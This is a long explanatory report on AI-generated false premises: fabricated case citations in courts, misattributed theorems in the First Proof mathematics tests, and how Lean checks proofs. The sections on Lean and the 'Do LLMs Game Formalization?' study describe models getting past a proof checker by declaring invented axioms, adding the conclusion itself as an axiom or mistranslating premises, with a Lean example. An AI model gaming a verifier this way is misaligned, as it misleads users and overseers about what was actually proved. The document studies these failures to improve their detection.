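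An opponent has the best motive to find a false authority, but that doesn't help much if the opponent doesn't check citations either. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. The city's lawyers cited one nonexistent case in asking for judgment without a trial and three more in a dispute about expenses. Withers's lawyers cited two nonexistent cases in reply to the first motion. Neither side noticed the other's false citations. The judge discovered that none of the six cases existed when she tried to look them up, according to her June 2026 sanctions order in *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi).

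On each side, an out-of-state lawyer used AI to write the briefs, and a local lawyer's signature went on them. One local lawyer discussed the drafts with her colleague but never checked the cases. The other let his colleague add his signature to filings he hadn't read. The city's lead lawyer had used legal research software that, by her first account, covered the states where her firm usually practiced, which did not include Mississippi. Her firm's written policy required lawyers to verify the software's results.

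The judge couldn't decide the city's motion on these briefs and canceled the trial. She removed all four lawyers from the case, fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each, and barred the two who had used AI from taking new cases in her district for two years. Their clients had to find new lawyers or, in Withers's case, continue without one. Withers's lead lawyer apologized at a hearing in January 2026, but in March she filed two more documents with nonexistent authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

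### A duty to check the other side's citations

Courts have begun to expect lawyers to look up the cases their opponents cite. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a September 2025 California appeal. The court fined one side's lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. It also refused to award attorney's fees to the other side, whose lawyers apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court raised them. In November a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, but did not punish him because he had cited no fake cases himself.

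The consequences went further in *Torres*, where the client lost his main argument on appeal because of the failure. But the lawyer had also written the fake cases into an order, which is worse than overlooking them in someone else's brief.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that it is a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. The professional rules cover what a lawyer signs or tells the court. He also said that lawyers used to check an opponent's citation only if it looked odd or supported something unusual, and that judges no longer accept this. April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these decisions, argues that the duty to check is an old one, because any good advocate should read the cases an opponent relies on and would then discover if any don't exist.

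Dawson's argument is persuasive for cases that matter to the outcome. A lawyer who answers a precedent without reading it is relying on an adversary's summary. But the duty shifts part of the cost of AI errors to the opposing party, who must pay a lawyer to look for them. It also does nothing for people without lawyers, who may have no subscription to a legal database. Automated citation checks could lower the cost, at least for cases that don't exist.

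### When the invented premise is a fact

Looking up the cited cases won't catch invented trial evidence, as a New Mexico murder appeal shows. Oscar Renee Sandoval was appealing his conviction for killing the mother of his children. His lawyer gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other material, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary". The brief the lawyer filed contained made-up police testimony and nonexistent witnesses, including apparently fictional statements that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt.

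In September 2026 New Mexico's Supreme Court fined the lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The appeal went to a public defender and was still pending.

The false premise here was the minor premise of the legal syllogism, the one about the facts. The law could have been accurate, and a citation checker would find nothing wrong with such a brief. Catching the error requires comparing the brief with the trial record, which both sides and the court have but which may run to thousands of pages. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to summarize the trial.

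### What the counts leave out

Charlotin's database held 1,522 decisions by the end of May 2026. Lee (2026) reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a tracker for the United Kingdom reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Both figures measure how often someone noticed the problem, though they are often taken as measures of how common it is.

Charlotin lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions for alleged AI use in judges' own decisions. He says that the total number of fake citations is necessarily larger. If courts detect 90% of such filings, 1,522 detections imply about 1,700 filings. If they detect 10%, the total is about 15,000. The database has no evidence for choosing between these estimates. Growth in the number of listed decisions doesn't show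 that lawyers are getting worse either, because it also rises when more people use AI, judges check more citations, or readers send in more examples.

The entries do not correspond exactly to filings. Of 50 entries dated from December 3 to 15, 2025, two concern the same Florida appeal. The user was a person representing themselves in 31 entries, a lawyer in 18, and a judge in Scotland in the remaining one. The judge's tribunal denied having used AI.

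Of the same entries, 41 list fabricated material, and only eight list nothing but false quotes or misrepresented sources. The database probably undercounts misgrounded citations by more than fabricated ones, because a nonexistent case is much easier to catch. AI tools may really invent cases that much more often than they misdescribe real ones, but in the tests of newer models, the models distorted the evidence in front of them more often than they made things up.

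To estimate the share that courts miss, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings, including those nobody had questioned. Without such checks, an error can go uncounted for a long time. A court signed an order relying on the *Twigg* citation, and an appeals court read a brief containing it, before anyone told a judge that it was fake.

### Whether a fake case matters if the law is right

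Lawyers caught citing invented cases often reply that they stated the law correctly. In *Lacey* this was partly true, as the table of errors shows, and Wilner observed that the hallucinations weren't far off in describing the law. But he dismissed this argument in a footnote as "a pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense".

The city's lead lawyer in the Mississippi case tried the same defense. In response, the judge quoted *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 decision from Alabama, in which the court called it "a stroke of pure luck" when real authorities support the claims that fake ones were cited for. The Alabama court also worried that if judges reduced the penalty whenever the law happened to be right, lawyers who already felt sure of their conclusions would have even less reason to check what an AI tool gave them.

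That settles whether to punish the lawyer. Whether to undo a ruling is harder, because a false premise doesn't make a conclusion false, and a judge who relied on *Twigg* may have reached the right result. The California Court of Appeal held that a court abuses its discretion when it relies "in material part" on fictional cases, even if the factors it considered were proper. The court reasoned that a judge deciding who keeps a dog weighs several factors against each other, and that the supposed holdings may have led the commissioner to give the parties' well-being and stability more weight than she otherwise would have. Fictional cases can therefore change the outcome even when the factors they cite are proper.

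The order still stands. The judges held that Torres had forfeited his objection because his own lawyer drafted the order and never raised the problem in the trial court. They could have excused the forfeiture but declined, because doing so would have let his lawyer escape the consequences of not checking.

Georgia's courts have come closer to making fabricated authority automatic grounds for reversal. The wife in *Shahid* argued that an order relying on nonexistent cases was void on its face, and the appeals court vacated it without considering whether the trial court had been right to refuse her. Georgia's Supreme Court did much the same in *Payne*. The argument for an automatic rule is that an appeals court can't review reasoning that depends on decisions that don't exist, and shouldn't have to guess what the judge would have done without them. The rule would also give whoever wins at trial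 a strong reason to check the order before the judge signs it.

Automatic reversal, however, would let a lawyer who spotted a fake case in a draft order say nothing, wait for the ruling, and use the fake case to overturn it if the client lost. Courts apply forfeiture partly to deter such tactics. In *Torres*, automatic reversal would have helped the side that wrote the order.

An automatic rule would also reverse orders in which the fake case was incidental. The commissioner had given a second reason for her ruling, that Torres had no substantial relationship with Kyra because he hadn't visited the dog in the past year. That finding doesn't depend on *Twigg* or *Teegarden*. If it was enough to decide the matter, reversal would have sent the parties back to court to reach the same result. Under the "material part" test, a court at least considers whether the ruling depended on the invented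 authority, although without a transcript of the hearing nobody could say how much this ruling did.

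## Mathematical proofs that cite theorems their sources do not contain

Mathematicians build proofs on results that other people have proved, citing the papers that contain them. Each cited theorem is a premise, because the proof relies on it without deriving it.

Suppose a proof cites a theorem that n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n ≥ 0, and concludes that 40² + 40 + 41 is prime. The conclusion follows from the cited theorem, but no such theorem exists, and 40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41. Trying a few values might not expose the error, because the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39.

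A proof can be faultless apart from a theorem it cites. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records errors in a proof separately from errors in the results it relies on. In the paper's demonstration, the tool finds nothing wrong with a theorem's own proof but still marks the theorem as affected, because the proof relies on a false lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one).

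Unlike a legal precedent, which counts because a court decided it, a theorem is true or false regardless of which paper contains it. If a citation is wrong but the theorem is true, anyone who can prove the theorem or find the right paper can repair the proof. A reader who discovers a bad citation therefore has to find out whether the theorem is true and whether anyone has proved it, which may be a research problem.

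### First Proof's second batch

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on the project's second test, which used ten problems from different fields. According to *Nature*, no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

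The organizers ran four AI systems between May 28 and June 1, 2026, with 24 hours for each and no human help. Three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and combine the results:

- System A, ProofCouncil, came from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and used mostly GPT-5.5 Pro.
- System B, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used the same model.
- System C was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro itself, which received one prompt per problem.
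- System D, Momus, came from Princeton and used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The systems produced 39 solutions, because a technical failure left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6. About 30 expert referees graded them, most of the work taking place over two days at Harvard. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined their reports into one of four verdicts:

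| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or correct mathematics with poor citations or writing | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that nobody can clearly salvage | 19 |

The top two verdicts counted as passes, and seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. ProofCouncil earned passes on six problems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT on five each, and Momus on one.

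The referees repeatedly noticed that the systems worked out routine steps in great detail but hurried over the hardest ones, where they would appeal to "standard arguments" or cite a paper that did not contain the result. Several rejected solutions did this. The organizers labeled solutions by problem and system, so 4C is ChatGPT's solution to problem 4.

### A citation that did all the work

Problem 4 came from Larry Guth, a geometer at MIT. It concerns a map that carries one four-dimensional box onto another without enlarging the area of any surface inside it. The first box has sides R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₄ and the second has sides S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃ ≤ S₄. The systems had to prove that there is a positive constant k such that, whenever R₁ ≤ kS₁, at least one of these holds:

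R₃R₄ > kS₃S₄

R₁R₂R₃R₄ > k S₁ S₂^(1/2) S₃^(3/2) S₄

The first box must be large by one of two measures. Guth proved this as a postdoc in a paper he never published.

ChatGPT's solution contains a "Quoted Theorem" that is essentially equivalent to the problem. The solution attributes this theorem to Proposition 9.1 of *Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles*, an earlier paper by Guth, and deduces the required result from it in a trivial step. The paper is real but contains no such statement, so the citation is misgrounded.

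All three referees caught the false citation. They needed to know enough geometry to read the notation and compare the quoted theorem with the paper, but they didn't need to know how to solve the problem.

Guth had already proved the proposition, so a theorem equivalent to it is also true. ChatGPT's argument may therefore be sound, with a valid inference and a true premise. But it gives no reason to believe the conclusion, because its only support for the premise is a false statement about what Guth's paper contains. A grader who checked the inference would find no error, nor would one who knew only that the proposition was true.

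### Two lemmas with no proof behind them

For problem 3, take non-negative weights that add up to 1. Toss a coin for each weight, with probability p of heads, and add up the weights whose coins land heads. For which p is the total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights?

The inequality fails at p = 0.4, for example. With three equal weights, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads, and the chance of that is 35.2%, less than 40%.

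The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old and only partly resolved. They wrote that the inequality might hold for every p up to 1/3, but that proving this could be about as hard as settling the conjecture.

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT both wrote proofs that depended on two lemmas, which they credited to published work. One lemma compares a weighted sum with the simpler case of equal weights, and the other estimates the chance that an equally weighted sum reaches its average. The referees found neither lemma in the sources ChatGPT cited, and neither seemed to appear in those the UCLA harness cited. The rest of ChatGPT's argument was straightforward and appeared correct.

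The referees constructed a counterexample to the comparison lemma in the UCLA solution, 3B, so that premise was false. ChatGPT's solution, 3C, cited its comparison lemma as a known result, but the referees noticed that even a slightly weaker version would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open.

Reading the cited papers was enough to show that the citations were wrong, but a reader needed new mathematics to find the counterexample and knowledge of the field to recognize the open conjecture. A reader with neither could reasonably have assumed that the lemmas were well known and that the systems had merely cited the wrong papers.

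ProofCouncil did better with a more limited claim. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also gave counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees judged the mathematics correct and partly new, and asked only for minor revisions.

### A real theorem, slightly misstated

Problem 5 is about a heat equation with random noise and an extra push wherever the temperature is zero. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over the possible states of this process that does not change over time. The systems had to prove or disprove that the process has at most one invariant measure.

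ChatGPT's solution, 5C, correctly shows that an invariant measure exists, which is the easy part. To show that it is unique, the solution cites a theorem about the process's resolvent, a weighted average over time of where the process goes from a given starting state. The proof requires this average to be absolutely continuous with respect to the known invariant measure, meaning that any set of states with zero probability under the measure also has zero probability under the average.

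The theorem establishes this for almost every starting state, which allows exceptions as long as the set of them has zero probability under the invariant measure. ChatGPT cited it as if it covered every starting state. The difference matters because a second invariant measure, if one existed, could be concentrated entirely on the exceptions.

One referee explained the error this way, and all three recommended rejection. The source contains a real theorem on the right subject, so to catch the mistake a reader had to compare the theorem's exact conditions with ChatGPT's version and understand why "almost" mattered. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

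ChatGPT's answer was still right. ProofCouncil proved that there is at most one invariant measure, and the referees rated its solution essentially flawless. A grader who checked only whether each system chose "prove" or "disprove" would have given both full credit.

### A missing fact and an invented definition

ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8, on matroids (structures that generalize the idea of linear independence), depends on a claim that it presents as known from the literature. One of the two sources it cites proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The specialists who refereed the solution concluded that nobody had published the claim. They thought it was probably true, but after a long search for a proof they had only some ideas. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the final verdict was to reject it.

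Checking that one paper lacks a theorem is fairly easy. Concluding that no paper contains it takes someone who knows the field well.

A definition can be a false premise too. Problem 10 was to prove that certain algebras have a property called proper proximality. Momus reasoned from a wrong definition it had made up, so its strategy had nothing to do with the problem. It cited a paper written before anyone had defined the property for algebras of this general kind, so anyone who knew the term's history could tell that the citation had to be wrong.

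### How often the references were wrong

Abouzaid and colleagues list the reference problems that the referees flagged. Including ChatGPT's invented proposition in problem 4, at least 24 of the 39 solutions had one:

- 11 left out work they should have cited, but had no incorrect citations.
- 9 had incorrect citations only.
- 4 had both faults.

A citation counts as "incorrect" here if it is wrong, does not support the claim, or is hallucinated. The list does not separate fabricated citations from real ones that fail to support the claim, but most of the verdicts describe real sources that do not contain the cited result.

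Solutions with an incorrect citation passed less often than those that only left citations out. Of the 11 solutions that only left out citations, eight passed. Of the 13 with an incorrect citation, three passed, two needed major revisions and eight were rejected. In seven of the eight rejected solutions, the incorrect citation was for a step or definition the argument needed. The eighth, Momus's solution to problem 9, would have failed anyway because it never gave the formula the problem asked for.

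Bad citations may not have caused all these failures. A system doesn't need to invent a source for a step it can prove, so incorrect citations will tend to appear in solutions where the system was stuck.

ChatGPT, the model the harnesses were built on, had at least one incorrect citation in seven of its ten solutions, compared with two of nine for ProofCouncil and two of ten for the UCLA harness. The harnesses tried to check citations, which may explain part of the difference. They also used far more computation. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 to run and the UCLA harness $4,799, while ChatGPT cost $117.

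The prompt may also have contributed. OpenAI's team supplied ChatGPT's prompt, which required a complete proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement and barred the model from returning until it had a complete proof. In the presupposition tests, models were also more likely to fabricate evidence when users demanded a report with citations. But First Proof did not test ChatGPT with a milder prompt, so the prompt's effect here is unknown.

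These rates probably overstate how often these systems would misattribute theorems in ordinary mathematical work. First Proof chose problems that nobody could answer by citing a closely related published proof, and dropped two candidates after models found published results that quickly settled them. A citation that supplied the main idea of a proof was therefore likely to be wrong. This gave the referees a reason to suspect any such citation, which journal referees often don't have.

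### A rule about poor citations

Some referees asked the editors where to draw the line between grades. The editors said that a comprehensible and mathematically correct solution should get at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations or writing. For a solution with a mathematical error or gap, the test was whether the referee felt so sure a specialist could fix it that the correction would not need review.

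Citations in mathematics credit earlier authors and support statements that the proof does not derive. For problem 2, on a version of the paper Möbius band, ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness closely followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, down to his labels, without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that copying like ProofCouncil's would probably get a human author's paper rejected immediately. Both solutions still passed, which is reasonable when only credit is at stake. Both systems had written out the argument, so a reader could check it without Schwartz's paper.

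The rule doesn't cover a proof missing an essential premise, because such a proof is not yet mathematically correct. In problem 2, ChatGPT credited a smooth construction of a Möbius band to Michael Sadowsky, whose version was not smooth enough. The solution passed because Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver had published a smooth construction in 1977, so correcting the reference would repair the argument. Its solution to problem 3 failed because nobody had proved the lemma it cited, so no other reference could replace the bad one.

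So the verdict on a wrong citation depended mostly on whether the premise was available elsewhere. That is a sensible test of whether a proof works, but it relies heavily on the referee knowing the literature. A referee who doesn't can easily mistake an unproved lemma for a proved one cited to the wrong paper, and pass the solution with a note about its references.

First Proof's referees were unusually well placed to catch false citations, because they were experts suggested by the people who wrote the problems. One referee for problem 2 was evidently Schwartz himself, who was shocked that the UCLA solution cited other papers on the subject but not his. Even so, Mohammed Abouzaid told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions."

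The rule also means that a pass shows little about the quality of a solution's citations. Eleven of the 17 solutions that passed had a reference problem of some kind.

### Better proofs, but still patchy citations

Newer systems have overtaken those that First Proof tested in May 2026. For the third batch, the organizers tested five systems in early October on ten new problems. The results, which First Proof (2026) published on October 14, show how the two leading systems did:

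| System | Correct solutions, out of 10 | Solutions with adequate citations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 7 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 | 4 | $36 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. All the solutions from Humanize, a harness for the open-weight model Kimi K3, contained major errors. People who use open-weight models may therefore still encounter failures that the leading systems now mostly avoid.

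In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so readers can see when a correct solution has inadequate citations, which they couldn't see from the second batch's single verdict. GPT-6 Astra had seven correct solutions but only four with adequate citations, so at least three of its correct solutions cited the literature inadequately, as did at least two of ProofCouncil's. But attribution means crediting the work a solution relies on, so a low score may reflect a missing acknowledgment rather than an invented theorem.

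The third batch also introduced negative scores, so a system could score lower for a wrong answer than for no answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same kind of penalty to discourage guessing. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left some of the problems unanswered.

In October, Jiang and colleagues, including several builders of the UCLA harness, reported that their new system Ansatz had passed all ten problems from the second batch. A model judged the solutions, accepting nine as complete and passing one for a partial result. These verdicts are hard to compare with the referees' because First Proof's human solutions had been public since June, and particularly because a model checking proofs may also accept a theorem that doesn't exist.

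Adamczewski and Bloom recount in *FrontierMath Erdős* that AI has solved major open problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's well-known problem about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found using Claude Fable 5. Other mathematicians can check a counterexample like this by direct calculation, so it needs few outside premises.

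OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems on October 6 and withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs by October 10, repairs that Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

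In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations in future releases. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every inference by computer. For the rest, mathematicians have to read the arguments and look up the cited theorems, as First Proof's referees did. First Proof needed about 30 experts for 39 solutions.

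## What a computer proof checker verifies and what it takes on trust

A proof assistant such as Lean checks most of the premises in a mathematical proof as well as the inferences, because a Lean proof can cite only results that Lean has already checked or axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. People still have to check the axioms, the definitions, and whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

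### How Lean accepts a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type of object, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof that every number has some property works like a function. Given the number 40, it returns a proof that 40 has the property.

People and AI models usually write tactics, which are commands that build the proof object. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, then computes what the finished object proves and compares that with the theorem. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that only the kernel certifies proofs, so it doesn't matter how a tactic or a language model found them.

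Most proofs also draw on Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). If a proof cites a theorem that doesn't exist, Lean immediately reports an unknown name. A proof that misstates a real theorem also fails, so ChatGPT's First Proof solution that treated an "almost every" theorem as an "every" theorem would not have compiled in Lean.

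### An invented axiom

A model can get around this by declaring the theorem it needs as an axiom. These lines do so with the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime:

```lean
import Mathlib

axiom prime_formula (n : ℕ) : Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)

theorem claim : Nat.Prime (40^2 + 40 + 41) := prime_formula 40

theorem nonsense : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  absurd (prime_formula 40) (by norm_num)

#print axioms claim
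```

The kernel substitutes 40 for n in the axiom, gets exactly the statement of `claim`, and accepts the proof, although 40² + 40 + 41 is 41 × 41. In the next theorem, the tactic `norm_num` proves that the same number is not prime. This contradicts the axiom, and Lean can derive anything from a contradiction, including 2 + 2 = 5.

The last line lists every axiom that `claim` depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list includes `prime_formula`, which shows that it was assumed, not proved. The command also reveals whether an author has written `sorry` in place of a missing proof, because Lean records it as an axiom called `sorryAx`.

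An honest Mathlib proof normally needs at most three axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal, as Carneiro (2025) sets out in his slides on Lean's logic.
- `Quot.sound`: when a construction groups equivalent objects together, equivalent objects become equal.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an object from any type that has one.

A tool called Comparator automates the check. The user supplies the theorem's statement in one file, and the proof comes in another. The sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permit only these three axioms. Comparator can also run a second, independently written kernel, which is a sensible precaution because Lean's own kernel has had at least one bug of the kind that can let an invalid proof through.

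### False premises in the published literature

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list is complete, in roughly 15,000 pages. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean version of the proof that is about 43.1 million lines long. Dozens of AI agents had produced it in 24 days, directed by Axiom's staff.

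The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing hypotheses. Axiom also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification.

*AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, traces that problem to a 1986 proof by Walter. The proof relied on a false closure claim, roughly that a certain operation never leads out of a given family of groups. The group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom and the group theorists Lyons and Solomon repaired the argument by proving a new theorem.

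Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself is true. Its proof had nevertheless relied on a false premise, the closure claim, for 40 years. A human reader could take that claim on trust and follow the rest of the proof, but Lean would not accept the rest without a proof of the claim, and none exists.

### Definitions and statements that mean something else

A wrong definition doesn't appear in the list of axioms. Suppose a model writes:

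```lean
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := n > 1

theorem claim2 : IsPrime (40^2 + 40 + 41) := by
  unfold IsPrime; norm_num
```

This compiles without any invented axiom. Lean attaches no meaning to the name `IsPrime`, so the theorem proves only that 1,681 is greater than 1. The definition can't be false because it makes no claim. The false premise is the reader's assumption that `IsPrime` means "prime", and it appears nowhere in the code.

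A proof checker also can't detect a mistranslated statement. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) reprints a dialogue that the mathematician Timothy Gowers imagined around 2000. A mathematician asks a computer whether every sufficiently large set of a certain density contains three numbers a, a + d and a + 2d. The computer says yes, take d = 0. This answer is correct but useless, because the three numbers are then the same. If someone forgot to require d ≠ 0 when stating the theorem in Lean, a proof of the trivial version would compile with a clean list of axioms.

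Some mistakes in a formal statement are easy to notice because they make it impossible to prove. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The dangerous mistakes make a statement weaker than intended, because a weaker statement is easier to prove.

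AI developers have released proofs of weaker statements alongside stronger claims. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, Buzzard estimates that around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume it did.

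Comparing the two versions can take a long time. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because the library lacks the necessary definitions. The statement of the finite simple groups theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all 26 sporadic groups. Buzzard wrote in November that he had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully.

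He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition accidentally left out a real simple group, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. The proof gives less protection against a definition that includes too much, because every finite simple group would still be on the list if the list also contained an extra group.

### What people checked in the Yang–Mills proof

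Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, a proof that the quantum version of the theory exists mathematically. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the proof included a part written in Lean and 1,147 pages of ordinary text, and that the committee planned to release the Lean part first.

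On November 3 the committee was still checking the Lean proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the members described this work as making sure that the definitions and problem statements were standard in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the informal one.

In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Even a flawless proof of that theorem could leave the announced result unproved. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

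The same approach works on the toy example. Someone who doubts the definition of `IsPrime` can try to prove `IsPrime 4`. The proof will succeed, which shows that the definition is wrong. Passing such tests doesn't prove that a definition is right, but each test passed rules out some errors. Choosing good tests takes people who know what the theory is supposed to do.

The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind its construction. Lean cannot detect this, because a derivation's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it first.

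### When every premise is an axiom

Most arguments outside mathematics have premises that nobody can derive from foundations. If someone wrote the airline argument in Lean, the holding in *Varghese* and the date of the passenger's injury would both have to be axioms. The list of axioms would show which premises the conclusion depends on, but not whether *Varghese* was a real decision or an invented one.

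In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) studied arguments of this kind. They gave 303 logic problems in English, each with premises and a conclusion, to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation. If they could prove neither, they were to answer "uncertain".

The researchers wanted to know whether the models would mistranslate a problem to make a proof compile. They looked for three main kinds of error:

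- Fabrication: the model adds an axiom that isn't among the premises.
- Mistranslation: the model changes a premise, for example by turning "some" into "all".
- Omission: the model leaves out a premise, or drops a condition from one.

Such errors seemed rare when a model did the whole task in one pass. In the basic version of the test, 94% to 98% of its "true" and "false" answers were correct. The researchers also told the models which answer to prove, sometimes hinting that a literal translation might not be enough. When the models couldn't prove that answer honestly, they mostly reported failure.

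An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 124 one-pass proofs that reached a wrong answer and found the translation faithful in 95. Of the other 29, at least 16 contained a fabricated axiom and at least eight a mistranslation. Omissions were more visible where a model had proved both answers to the same problem. In those cases, the judge found 17 fabrications, six omissions and four mistranslations among 27 unfaithful proofs of the wrong answer.

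Splitting the task into two stages produced more trouble. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with instructions to supply a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. The judge sorted 105 of these cases:

| What GPT-5 had done | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added the conclusion itself as an axiom | 59 |
| Added common knowledge that the premises didn't state | 17 |
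| Added an invented claim | 13 |
| Added an axiom that created a contradiction | 12 |
| Mistranslated something | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

The most common fabrication resembles ChatGPT's "Quoted Theorem" in First Proof, which was essentially the problem ChatGPT had to solve. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after its first proof attempts failed. On problems where it added axioms in some runs but not in others, it averaged 2.06 attempts in the runs where it added them and 1.31 in the rest.

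A simple program can catch these additions by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but its errors were harder to find because it made them in the first stage.

In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The conclusion needs a further premise linking Tokyo to those games. DeepSeek-R1 translated the first premise as if it were already about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial. The model's reasoning included a note that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Its answer, "true", matched the answer key, and the judge missed the substitution.

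GPT-5 kept the two statements separate, failed to connect them, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain" even though its proof compiled. A fabricated axiom therefore doesn't always mean the model presented the result as proved.

Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand. The judge had missed errors in six, including cases where the model replaced one predicate with another. It had also wrongly flagged some translations that were logically equivalent to the original. The 50 verdicts came from proofs that were already under suspicion, so they don't show how often the judge misses errors in other proofs. In another problem, the judge missed a mistranslation that turned designs by Max into designs that Max adores.

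Both models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may fabricate less. But the kernel would accept the same mistranslations from any model, because the English isn't part of its input.

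## Invented references in scientific papers

Scientists also build on results from earlier papers, but no proof assistant can derive the outcome of an experiment. A reader who doubts a cited finding has to get the paper and read it. Computers can, however, quickly check whether the cited paper exists. In 2026 several research groups ran this check on whole conference proceedings and on millions of journal articles. They covered every paper in a collection, so their results give rates, unlike the counts of court cases.

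### How RefChecker tests a reference

In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem examined accepted papers from the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and from USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They built a program for the purpose, and its documentation, Russinovich's *RefChecker*, describes two stages. The program first looks up each reference in five bibliographic databases and sets it aside for closer inspection if:

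- none of the databases contains it;
- it names at least three authors, and fewer than 60% of them match the real ones;
- its identifier, such as a DOI, belongs to a different paper;
- its link is broken or leads to a different paper.

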